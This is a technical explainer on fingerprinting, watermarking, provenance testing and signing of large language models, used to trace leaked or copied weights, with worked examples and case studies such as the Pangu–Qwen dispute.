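Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt at this with models that write text. They trained each model to answer ten secret questions with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each question was a string of nonsense drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names or random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". They mixed the ten pairs with fifty ordinary instructions and answers to keep the model from producing nonsense for every user. Training the fingerprint into a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one chip.

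The researchers then fine-tuned 11 fingerprinted models on thousands of unrelated examples. Depending on the model, 32 to 78 per cent of the secret questions still got the right answer. With a second version of the method, all ten questions did, but the developer needs the suspect's weights to check them, so this version can't be used on a model available only through a website. Rewriting the questions as a conversation with an assistant preserved all the fingerprints in 11 of 12 tests and 75 per cent of them in the other. However, a model should give the secret answer only to the real questions, and after one round of fine-tuning, one model also gave it to over a third of questions that merely resembled them.

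These tests checked whether a model was the publisher's own. To tell fifty partners apart, a developer would need different questions for each. Whoever runs the website can read the questions it receives, and a string of Chinese characters and Pokémon names stands out, so the developer should assume that it can use each question only once. Ten questions per partner would soon run out.

### Thousands of ordinary-looking questions

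Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, tried to fit far more questions into a model and make them look normal. They had a language model write sentences that each began with a common English word, and used the openings of these sentences as the questions. The fingerprint is the word the marked model produces next.

That word must be unusual enough that other models rarely choose it, but plausible enough that learning it does not distort the model. The method ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones until the skipped tokens add up to 80 per cent, and picks one of the next three at random. In the earlier boat example, "river" and "canal" together make up 80 per cent, so the secret answer would be one of the next three words, perhaps "stream", "estuary" or "coast".

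Learning thousands of odd answers can still damage a model, so the researchers pulled it back towards the original after every training step:

new weights = 0.25 × updated weights + 0.75 × original weights.

They also mixed in ordinary text from the original model. With both precautions, they fitted 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its benchmark scores. Earlier designs had either used questions that were easy to spot or damaged the model after a few hundred fingerprints.

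Plausible answers preserve the model's quality better than random ones and are more likely to survive fine-tuning. With 1,024 fingerprints, the model averaged 61.1 on six benchmarks when the researchers used plausible answers, compared with 55.8 when they used random answers and the same precautions. Fine-tuning on a common set of instructions left 77 per cent of the plausible answers intact but only 9 per cent of the random ones. Without the precautions, 97 per cent of the plausible answers survived, but the benchmark average fell to 58.0, so a developer has to trade some durability for quality. When the model started with 8,192 fingerprints, over 60 per cent survived, leaving nearly 5,000 usable questions.

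Having many questions also protects innocent websites. Because the developer picked each answer at random from three candidates, an unrelated model has at most a one in three chance of matching it. If the developer asks M questions, the chance that an unrelated model matches at least m of them is no more than

e^(−2 × (m − M ÷ 3)² ÷ M),

as long as m is more than a third of M. For 60 matches out of 100, this comes to less than one in a million. The developer can therefore lose 40 per cent of its fingerprints to fine-tuning and still have a convincing result.

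A developer with many partners would rather not run a separate training job for each one. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) proposes generating the fingerprint's weights from a text description, and reports that most of these fingerprints survived quantisation and fine-tuning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) edits a single layer so that the model's answers, taken together, encode a structured identity, which is closer to a payload than to a list of passwords. The paper reports that average benchmark accuracy fell by at most 0.02.

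### When partners compare copies

If every copy is marked differently, two partners can find the marks by comparing their copies, since the marks are where the copies differ. A partner with only one copy can't make this comparison.

A plain recipient number can identify the wrong partner when recipients blend their copies. In six bits, 17 is 010001 and 18 is 010010. If partners 17 and 18 blend their copies in equal parts, the developer can still read the first four bits, which are the same in both copies. The last two cancel out, and the developer reads them more or less at random. The result could be 16, 17, 18 or 19, so half the time the number belongs to an innocent partner.

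Dan Boneh and James Shaw studied this problem in 1995 to trace pirated software and other digital files. Their approach relies on the marking assumption. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) explains this as the assumption that attackers cannot change a mark in places where all their copies are the same. The developer marks each recipient's copy with a long string of bits, chosen so that any mixture colluding recipients can make still points to at least one of them. The length of Boneh and Shaw's codes grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders.

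In 2003 Gábor Tardos found codes whose length grows only with the square, and proved that no code can do fundamentally better. His original formula is

length in bits = 100 × c² × ln(1 ÷ ε),

where c is the largest number of colluders the code should withstand and ε is the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. Tardos rounded the logarithm up to a whole number. For three colluders and a chance of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, which he would round to 14, and the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits. Six colluders would require four times as many.

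### How Tardos's code finds a colluder

For each position in the code, the developer secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1. Each recipient then gets a 1 in that position with probability p and a 0 otherwise. When a leaked copy turns up, the developer goes through the positions where it contains a 1 and scores every recipient:

- a recipient who also has a 1 gains √((1 − p) ÷ p) points;
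- a recipient who has a 0 loses √(p ÷ (1 − p)) points.

If p is 0.1, a 1 is rare. When the leaked copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains 3 points, and a recipient who has a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 3 and a 90 per cent chance of losing a third, so their average is zero. The colluders score higher than that over thousands of positions, because every 1 in the leaked copy must have come from at least one of them. They can choose which of their bits to use at each position, but they don't know p, so they can't tell which choices would expose them. In the example with 12,600 bits, Tardos's rule accuses anyone who scores more than 840.

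Each innocent partner has a one-in-a-million chance of being accused. Among fifty partners, the chance of accusing anyone innocent is about one in 20,000.

Tardos's code was much longer than it needed to be. Later researchers shortened it by also counting the positions where the leaked copy has a 0 and by tightening the analysis. For large groups of colluders, they cut the constant from 100 to about 4.9. That would mean around 610 bits in the example, but small groups need a larger constant, so over 1,000 bits is a safer estimate for three colluders.

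DeepMarks, a 2018 method by Huili Chen and colleagues, brought anti-collusion codes to neural networks by storing a different code in the weights of each user's copy. The codes came from an older family based on combinatorial designs, and they can be very short. With seven recipients and seven bits each, for example, the positions where two colluders both have a 1 are enough to identify the pair. Tardos's original formula would require 5,600 bits for two colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation. The short codes are safe only if the colluders combine their copies in the expected way, such as by averaging them. *Towards Traitor Tracing* recommends Tardos's codes for marks that the developer checks through a model's answers, because it is hard to predict how a mixture of copies will answer.

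It is less clear whether a model has room for such long codes. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that existing fingerprints may hold too few bits. This may be less of a problem for large language models. The forensic watermark that Brown and colleagues tested put 640 bits into one layer, so 20 such layers could hold 12,600 bits if the layers didn't interfere with one another. Blending three copies would weaken the mark to a third of its strength on bits where the copies disagree, but that is still about twice the noise. The developer would then misread roughly 2 per cent of those bits, and a somewhat longer code could make up for the errors.

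The same paper criticizes tracing codes for working only after a leak. It proposes marking image models so that blending two copies produces an unusable model. That would be better than tracing if it also worked for language models, though it would not stop a partner from leaking a single copy.

### Catching colluders through a chat window

Query fingerprints need a different defence. If no two copies share a secret question, colluders who run their copies side by side will notice that only one gives the odd answer, and can refuse to reply. In *Scalable Fingerprinting*, Nasery and colleagues therefore made the sets of questions overlap by assigning each question to each copy at random, with a probability of 24.3 per cent. To trace the copy behind a website, the developer asks the website every question. Whenever the secret answer comes back, each copy that learned that question gets a point,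 and the copy with the most points is the suspect.

The researchers simulated 2,048 copies and groups of three colluders. Tracing became almost perfectly reliable with about 2,048 questions in total, or roughly 500 per copy. The arithmetic explains why. Any three copies share about

2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29 questions.

The colluders see no disagreement on those 29 questions, so they answer them as usual. Each colluder scores 29 points, while an innocent copy has learned only about seven of the 29.

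Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of questions that the researchers can prove is enough rises about 25-fold between three colluders and four, whereas the length of Tardos's code less than doubles. The researchers consider large groups unlikely because four colluders who run four copies pay four times as much for computing. That argument is weaker if the colluders merge their copies into one model, which costs no more to run than the original. The paper's collusion tests don't include merging, but the researchers did merge a fingerprinted model with an unmarked one. At least 61 per cent of 1,024 fingerprints survived when the fingerprinted model made up half of the merge, but no more than 12 per cent survived when it made up a fifth.

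*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) proposes a two-step investigation for models that several organisations train together. Each copy learns to answer the same secret inputs differently, according to a Tardos code. Investigators first query the leaked model, and its answers should expose at least one guilty party. This gives them grounds to request the weights, which contain a longer code that can then identify the others.

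### Marks that follow a model down a chain

Several organizations may have legitimately modified a model before it leaks. A partner might fine-tune it on medical texts and license the result to a hospital group, which adapts it again. *LineageMark* lets each developer in this chain add a watermark with its own key and check it later without the original model or anyone else's key.

Its designers put four 32-bit marks into small language models, with a full round of fine-tuning between each mark and the next. All four were perfectly readable at every stage, in medicine, law and mathematics. Two older methods did much worse, and by the end some of their early marks could be read no better than by chance. In a separate test, they added marks for 12 users, and all 12 survived. The largest model had only 1.3 billion weights, so the results may not hold for frontier models. The marks also don't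 record the order they were added in, and someone who passes the model on illegally has no reason to add one.

Checking for LineageMark requires the suspect model's weights, but another kind of watermark can be detected in the text a model writes. It uses a secret key to make some words slightly more frequent, and a detector with the key counts those words. Someone who has the weights can usually switch this watermark off, because it is normally added by the software that picks the tokens. Researchers can instead train the watermark into the weights, but Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, found that doing this to a model already fine-tuned for mathematics reduced its score on a mathematics test almost to zero.

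WAPITI avoids training the fine-tuned model again. The developer trains the watermark into the original base model once, works out how much each weight changed, and adds the same changes to the fine-tuned version:

marked fine-tuned model = fine-tuned model + λ × (marked base model − base model),

where λ sets the strength. In tests on two families of models, the detector gave a marked text a higher score than an unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models kept nearly all their abilities.

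This method helps with tracing because the developer can examine whatever the website has published, without needing a secret question. But one set of changes marks every copy in the same way, so telling fifty partners apart would take fifty keys and fifty of the expensive training runs on the base model. A detector that is right 92 per cent of the time on a pair of texts would also need many texts before anyone should accuse a partner.

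### Hosts that try to hide the fingerprint

Most early tests measured whether fingerprints survive ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. A company that knowingly runs a stolen model has a reason to try to defeat the fingerprint deliberately. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against a host that has the weights and knows how the method works, but doesn't know the secret questions.

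The host almost always avoided detection. In the main results, no secret question produced a valid match for eight of the ten methods, including Xu and colleagues' and the one in *Scalable Fingerprinting*. A ninth failed on 94 per cent of questions. The host's model usually lost less than a tenth of its benchmark performance, so customers might not have noticed. The researchers tested chatbots with up to about 8 billion weights, but not reasoning models or models that use tools.

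The remaining method, a text watermark that appears only when the model writes about a chosen subject, held up best. It still failed on 65 per cent of questions, but Nasery and colleagues call it a promising direction. A developer could ask more questions and combine the weak evidence from each.

Anshul Nasery is the lead author of both *Scalable Fingerprinting* and the paper that defeated it. In the later paper, he and his co-authors ask designers to plan for a hostile host from the start, rather than defending the old design. Their result suggests that the survival rates in the earlier papers are weak evidence of whether a fingerprint would survive a determined thief.

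Some designs from 2026 rely less on memorised answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its answers on a chosen subject in a characteristic way, whatever words it uses. The developer asks ordinary questions and looks for that pattern across many replies. The designers recognised the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and conditions they tried, with no false alarms from unmarked models. That is a strong result, but earlier designs also did well in their designers' own tests, so outsiders should try to defeat the method before anybody relies on it.

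*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) looks for questions that the original model already answers in a distinctive way, without adding anything to the model. It allows only a limited set of answers to each question, which makes the replies easier to score. This could help a developer recognise its model, but not identify the partner responsible for a leak, because all fifty copies would answer the same way.

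As with weight watermarks, then, a missing match proves little, but a large number of matches is still strong evidence.

### The partner whose copy was stolen

A perfect match with partner 17's copy does not show whether someone on the partner's staff leaked it or an intruder stole it, because the mark would be the same either way.

A chance match could also wrongly implicate partner 17. LineageMark counts a mark as present if at least 75 per cent of its bits match, and 200 trials with wrong keys produced one false match, a rate of 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a developer that tries fifty partners' keys on an unrelated model could have up to a 25 per cent chance of at least one false match. A stricter threshold would reduce this risk. If the developer required at least 30 of the 32 bits to match, and each bit of an unrelated model had an even chance of matching, the chance of a false match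 across all fifty keys would be about 6 in a million.

Somebody could also frame partner 17. Once a query fingerprint has come up in a dispute, its question and answer are no longer secret, and somebody could train another model to give the same answer. The developer should therefore keep some questions in reserve and give more weight to answers that outsiders could not have known.

An employee of the developer could even leak partner 17's copy and let partner 17 take the blame. Nasery and colleagues suggest deriving the secret answers from a cryptographic key, so that a developer cannot invent a fingerprint afterwards. This prevents false claims of ownership, but it doesn't help partner 17 if the developer's employee leaked the genuine copy. In 1996 the cryptographers Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed a more thorough solution, called asymmetric fingerprinting. The recipient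 gets a marked copy that the seller never sees, so a leaked copy cannot have come from the seller. Doing this for a file of several terabytes would probably take a great deal of computation.

A cheaper approach is to write a contract that makes each partner responsible for keeping its copy safe, whoever takes it. The mark then only has to show whose copy leaked, and the developer can hold partner 17 liable for poor security without accusing its staff of theft. If partner 17 runs the model at five sites, a separate mark for each site would show where to start looking for an intruder and give the partner a fair chance to clear the people at the other four.

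## Recognising an unmarked copy: the Pangu and Qwen dispute

A developer has to add a watermark or a query fingerprint to a model before it leaks. A developer that has not done this can still look for an intrinsic fingerprint, a trait that the model acquired in training and that unrelated models lack. In July 2025 an anonymous group used such a trait to accuse Huawei of building a model on one of Alibaba's. This was not a leak, because Alibaba had published its model for anyone to download. But the dispute is a useful test of the method because both models were public, so anyone could repeat the comparison.

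### The claim about Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying a smaller model's weights into a larger one and training the result further.

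The group looked at the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Every layer of a language model has four tables of these weights, called query, key, value and output. The group calculated each table's standard deviation, which measures how widely its weights are spread. For each kind of table, the standard deviations from successive layers form a curve. The group rescaled every curve to the same average and spread, so that only its shape mattered, and calculated the correlation between the curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means the curves have the same shape, and 0 means they have no relation.

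The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models with a known history. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same curves as the original. A mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one still resembled its parent. These checks suggest that the method recognises real descendants, but they don't rule out that it matches unrelated models too often.

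### Huawei's denial and the meaning of 0.927

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

The accusers had also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that assigned copyright to "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports Huawei's answer that it followed open-source licences and labelled the code it reused. This is a reasonable explanation of the line, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model without copying the weights, but it does not explain the correlations.

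Some commenters on Chinese developer forums objected that standard deviations are not enough to show that one model derives from another. The objection has some merit, because Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each of its curves has only 48 points, and neighbouring points are often similar. Two curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 11, 13, 14 have a correlation of 0.99.

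Answering this objection requires running the method on many pairs of unrelated models and counting how many reach 0.927. Twelve models make only 66 pairs. Even if the other 65 were all unrelated and none scored as high, the true rate of false matches could still be as much as 4.5 per cent. The evidence is weaker than that, because many of the pairs share a model or a developer.

The group's paper later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The paper's removal is not evidence for either side. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. Other researchers have also suggested that Huawei built Pangu on Qwen2.5, while Zhang and Goldstein (2025) list Pangu among models "of unclear origin" in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*.

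Huawei could probably settle the dispute by showing independent experts its training logs and earliest checkpoints. A model trained from scratch produces near-random text at first, whereas one built from Qwen's weights would have started with much of Qwen's ability.

### Comparing models whose weights have moved

Comparing two files weight by weight fails if somebody has reordered the parts of one model, which can be done without changing its answers. HuRef, a method from 2024, avoids this by comparing products of weight tables that do not depend on the order. Suppose a small piece of a model has query weights 2 and 5 and key weights 3 and 1. Multiplying them in pairs and adding gives

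2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11.

If both lists are reversed, the sum is 5 × 1 + 2 × 3, which is still 11. HuRef is therefore less likely to miss a reordered copy, but Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found other changes that hide a copy from it. HuRef also cannot compare models whose tables have different sizes.

REEF, published in 2025, can. It compares activations, which are the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it processes text. The investigator gives both models the same texts and makes a table for each model, showing how similar its activations are for every pair of texts. After centring both tables around zero, the investigator calculates

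similarity = sum of (K × L) ÷ √(sum of K² × sum of L²),

where K and L are matching entries in the two tables. Tables with the same pattern score 1. The number of texts determines the size of the tables, so the models themselves can differ in size. The drawback is that most competent models will treat two recipes as more alike than a recipe and a contract. Unrelated models can therefore have fairly similar tables.

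Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, compares embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for every token in a model's vocabulary. It looks for the rotation that best turns one model's rows into the other's. The rotation should be close to no rotation, or to a simple reordering, if one model descends from the other, and should look random if the models are unrelated.

This works even if the developer has replaced the vocabulary. Huawei would have had to do so if it started from Qwen, because the two models split text into tokens differently. Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embedding table of a small Qwen model and trained a new one for another vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, MDIR found no significant link to the original. It had correctly matched 828 of the table's 896 columns by 3.3 billion tokens, and all of them by 4.8 billion.

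They also compared the methods on a public benchmark, LeaFBench. The last column of the table shows the share of related pairs each method recognised at a threshold that falsely matched 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | Related pairs recognised at 1% false matches |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| HonestAGI's method | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

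Surprisingly, the method behind the Pangu accusation did better on the benchmark than both HuRef and REEF, which makes it harder to reject the accusation by faulting the method. However, the benchmark leaves out pruned models (those with parts removed) and models enlarged from smaller ones, so it is not a close test of the Pangu claim. Zhang and Goldstein also designed the top-scoring method, and a fair comparison would come from someone whose own method is not being tested.

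*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also reports perfect results for another method based on weight tables, tested on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. With no false matches among 90 independent pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be about 3 per cent. That may be low enough for examining one suspected copy, but not for searching a public site with thousands of models.

### Exact odds for two sets of weights

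Zhu and colleagues wanted to calculate the chance of a false match instead of estimating it from examples. They start from the observation that the hidden units in a layer, its small calculating parts, have no natural order. A developer sets the units' initial weights at random, and ordinary training treats every unit alike, so the units are equally likely to end up in any order.

This allows an investigator to make fair comparisons without training any more models. The investigator shuffles the units of the first model to make, say, 99 copies, and measures how similar each copy is to the suspect. If the two models are unrelated, the original order is no more likely to resemble the suspect than the shuffled ones are. If the suspect descends from the first model, its units will usually still be in the original order, so the unshuffled model will stand out. The result is a p-value, the chance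 that unrelated models would look at least this similar:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ 100.

If no shuffled copy is as similar, p is 0.01. If 30 are, p is 0.31, and there is no reason for suspicion. An investigator who accuses only when p is 0.01 will wrongly accuse 1 per cent of unrelated models, whatever data the two developers used. The investigator also does not have to trust the suspect's developer's account of its training.

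A test with 99 copies cannot produce a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs are in the same order. They tried the tests on the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same layout. The faster tests picked out all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's usual number format to represent. The developers of one related model had copied it from Llama 2 and then trained it on another 750 billion tokens.

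Shared training data did not cause false matches. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same texts from different random starting weights and compared them at four stages. The p-values from the faster tests ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, as expected for unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein found something similar with four small models, trained from two random starts on two sets of texts. MDIR matched the models that shared a random start but not those that shared only their training texts.

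That last experiment also shows an unusual way a false accusation could arise. Two developers' models would match if they started from identical random weights, even if neither developer had copied the other's trained model. *SeedPrints* goes further and uses traces of the random starting weights to identify a model throughout its training. Two large companies are unlikely to start from the same weights by chance, but students who use the same software with the same default seed could.

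The exact test fails if a thief reorders the units after copying the model, because the original order then no longer stands out. It also needs two models with the same layout. For these cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that lines up the units before comparing them. It still recognised a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 after they replaced a main part of one layer with a newly trained one, and this held for each of the 32 layers. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, although its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. In the experiment with shared texts, it gave one value of 0.027. An investigator using the common threshold of 0.05 would have accused an innocent developer, so a serious accusation needs a much stricter threshold.

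### Judging a model by its answers

All these methods need the suspect model's weights or activations, which a company running a closed model will not hand over. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that uses only the models' answers. The investigator checks whether the suspected parent agrees with the suspect more often than any control model does. The controls are models known to be unrelated to the suspect, and they are needed because even unrelated models will often agree when there is only one sensible way to continue a sentence.

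Imagine that an investigator sends 1,000 prompts to a suspect, its possible parent and ten controls. The suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 prompts and with the closest control on 540. A standard measure of whether such a gap could be chance is

z = (a − b) ÷ √(2 × m × (1 − m) ÷ n),

where a and b are the two shares, m is their average and n is the number of prompts. Here

z = (0.62 − 0.54) ÷ √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.6.

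A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 7,000 comparisons. Multiplying by ten to allow for the ten controls gives a probability of about 0.15 per cent, so the investigator could reasonably conclude that the models are related. With only 100 prompts and the same shares, z would be about 1.1, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. If the closest match is a control, the test stops without finding a parent.

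The calculation accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but the result can still mislead if the controls are poorly chosen. For example, if the suspect and its supposed parent both learned from the same collection of medical texts and none of the controls did, the two could agree unusually often on medical questions even though neither derives from the other. The investigator needs controls of similar ability, age and training data, which can be hard to find when developers keep their data secret.

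Without such controls, agreement between two models is a poor guide to whether one was copied from the other. Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities and found that Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two models trained separately. Zhang and Goldstein also cite research showing that models of different origin can give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

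Tests that compare answers and tests that compare weights can give different results for distilled models. A model trained on another's answers may agree with it very often, so an answer-based test could report a relationship. Zhu and colleagues' weight-based tests treat the two models as independent, because the distilled one began with its own random weights. Neither result is wrong, but only the weight-based test helps to show whether somebody copied the files. An investigator who finds a match in the answers should therefore try to get the weights before alleging theft.

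Merged models are also difficult to trace because they have more than one parent. The answer test looks for the single closest model, so it might identify one parent and miss the other. Weight tests can work better when a developer has joined whole layers from different models. For example, Zhu and colleagues found parts of Mistral 7B in a model called StripedHyena, and Zhang and Goldstein worked out which layers of Mistral 7B another company had stacked to make SOLAR-10.7B. Weight tests may not work as well on averaged merges, like the ones that spread NovelAI's stolen models, because these mix the parents' weights together.

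Some newer tests use more carefully chosen questions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* searches for prompts that reveal a base model's consistent preferences between tokens. The paper reports a high detection rate and almost no false matches on around 700 fine-tuned or quantised versions of five models. *Stemma* (2026) needs only ordinary text from the suspect, but assumes that neither the model nor its interface has been adapted to evade the test. That is reasonable for an honest company that has forgotten to credit its source, but a thief might well make such changes.

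If the suspect's interface returns the scores it gives to possible tokens, their geometry can also identify it. Many models scale their last set of internal numbers to a fixed length before multiplying them by a final table of weights. With just two numbers, a and b, the scaling could ensure that a² + b² = 1. If the final weights turn them into scores of 3a and 2b, every pair of scores satisfies

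(first score ÷ 3)² + (second score ÷ 2)² = 1,

which is the equation of an ellipse. A model with final weights of 4 and 1 would produce a different ellipse. Real models have the same kind of shape in thousands of dimensions. But fine-tuning the last table changes the shape, and commercial services increasingly withhold the scores.

Provenance tests have also attracted commercial interest. Cisco released a Model Provenance Kit in 2026. Because Cisco sells security products, customers should look for independent tests of the kit's error rates, particularly on unrelated models with similar training data.

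### The skill that gave Llama3-V away

In 2024, developers exposed a copied model using much simpler evidence. They noticed that Llama3-V, released by a group at Stanford, closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model that can read images. According to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), scientists from Tsinghua University had developed the original. Two of the Stanford students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised on 3 June for failing to credit them.

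Zhang and Goldstein describe how an unusual skill helped expose the copy. Investigators showed the model rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and checked whether it gave the corresponding modern characters. Few developers would train a model to do this, so the skill worked like a query fingerprint, although nobody had planted it.

The strength of such evidence depends on who else had the training data. If the inscriptions and their readings were in a public collection, another developer could have trained on them too. If the original developers prepared the examples themselves and kept them private, the same skill in another model would be very hard to explain without copying or distillation. Shared mistakes would be more convincing, because two models can learn the right reading from different books but are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

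The case also ended differently from the Pangu dispute. The students admitted the copying, so nobody had to decide how strong a correlation counts as proof. As with Pangu, the original was an open model, so the students' offence was failing to credit it rather than obtaining its weights.

### A family of models, not one copy

An intrinsic fingerprint shows which family a model belongs to, so it matches every identical copy equally well. Without planted marks, an accidental difference between copies might still indicate which partner's copy leaked. If a partner had fine-tuned its copy before it leaked, the leaked weights should be closer to that version than to the other partners' copies, though the developer would need access to that version to check.

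A family match may not show who made a model or who leaked it. Zhu and colleagues compared the leaked model Miqu with Llama 2 70B and again got a p-value too small for the computer's number format, while two unrelated models of the same layout scored 0.54 and 0.57. This independently supports Mistral's statement that it had built Miqu by retraining Llama 2. But a hobbyist's fine-tuned Llama 2 would also have matched, so the test does not show that Miqu came from Mistral or which customer's employee leaked it.

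A match does not show who copied whom, either. If models A and B are related, A may come from B, B may come from A, or both may come from a third model. Zhang and Goldstein say their method cannot yet work out such family trees. Release dates help, but a company may have trained a model long before publishing it, so an investigator may need dated checkpoints or other records to establish which model came first.

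### Models that nobody can test

A test can recognise a stolen model only if outsiders can examine its weights or its answers. A company that used a stolen model only to write its own software would show them neither, and the same is true of an intelligence agency that ran one on an isolated network. If thieves exposed only one stolen model in ten, even a perfect test could recognise at most a tenth of stolen models.

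If the owner did obtain some of the files, a small part of the model might be enough, because MDIR compares one pair of tables at a time and can begin with the embedding table alone. Zeng et al. report that their comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a graphics card made for home computers. However, improving these methods would not help the owner get the files.

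## Signed files and custody records

A watermark can lead investigators to one copy of a model, but they need records to find out who held that copy. Those records must reliably identify each file. Digital signatures make this possible, although developers mostly use them to protect people who download a model, not to trace leaks.

### How a developer signs a model

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain that one team usually trains a model and another deploys it. When a model appears on a public site, nothing shows that it matches what its developer produced.

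*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how software can sign a model. The software hashes every file in the model, including the weights and settings. It then lists the file names and hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing does not change the model itself.

Signing requires two keys, a private one that the developer keeps secret and a public one that anybody may have. Current software mostly uses more complicated mathematics, but an older method called RSA shows the idea with small numbers. Suppose the manifest's hash is 4, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The developer's signature is

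4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16.

A user who receives the signature calculates

16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4.

This matches the manifest's hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody had altered the manifest, its hash would no longer be 4 and the check would fail. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but not from those in real RSA keys, which are hundreds of digits long. Once the signature passes, the user's software hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with those in the manifest.

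Anyone who stole the private key could sign models as the developer. Sigstore, a signing service, reduces this risk by checking the signer's identity through an online account and issuing a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. It also records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as protection against a "rogue insider" who signs models in the company's name. The log can't prevent such a signature, but the company can find it by checking the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch for unexpected entries.

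### Who signs and who checks

By late 2026, some large companies were signing the models they published. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives one method for checking Granite models from version 5.0 onward and another for earlier versions, but still describes signing as experimental.

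Google tested a different arrangement on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype, in which the site signs each model during upload using the identity of the uploader's account. This would not have stopped the Miqu leak. If Hugging Face had worked this way in 2024, the leaked model would have received a valid signature in the name of Miqu Dev, because a signature shows who vouched for the files without establishing that they had any right to them.

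More companies seem to sign models than to check the signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that producers had begun signing models but that checking the signatures when a server loads a model was still manual. He has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. In his tests, hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added up to 53 per cent.

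### What a hash can do after a leak

A signature does not prevent anyone from reading or copying a model. It might even help a thief sell the model, because a buyer could use the developer's public key to confirm that the stolen files are genuine.

Hashes are more useful to the developer, which can hash a leaked model's files and look for matches in its records. If every recipient's copy has a different watermark, each copy also has a different hash, so the developer can identify the recipient of an unaltered leaked file without reading the watermark.

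Changing a single weight changes its file's hash, so a fine-tuned or quantised copy usually won't match the manifest. A lightly altered copy may still match in part, because large models are usually split into many files and the manifest lists a separate hash for each. If a thief alters one file out of a hundred, the other 99 still match. Those matches show that the model is the developer's, but they may not show whose copy it was if the watermark was in the altered file.

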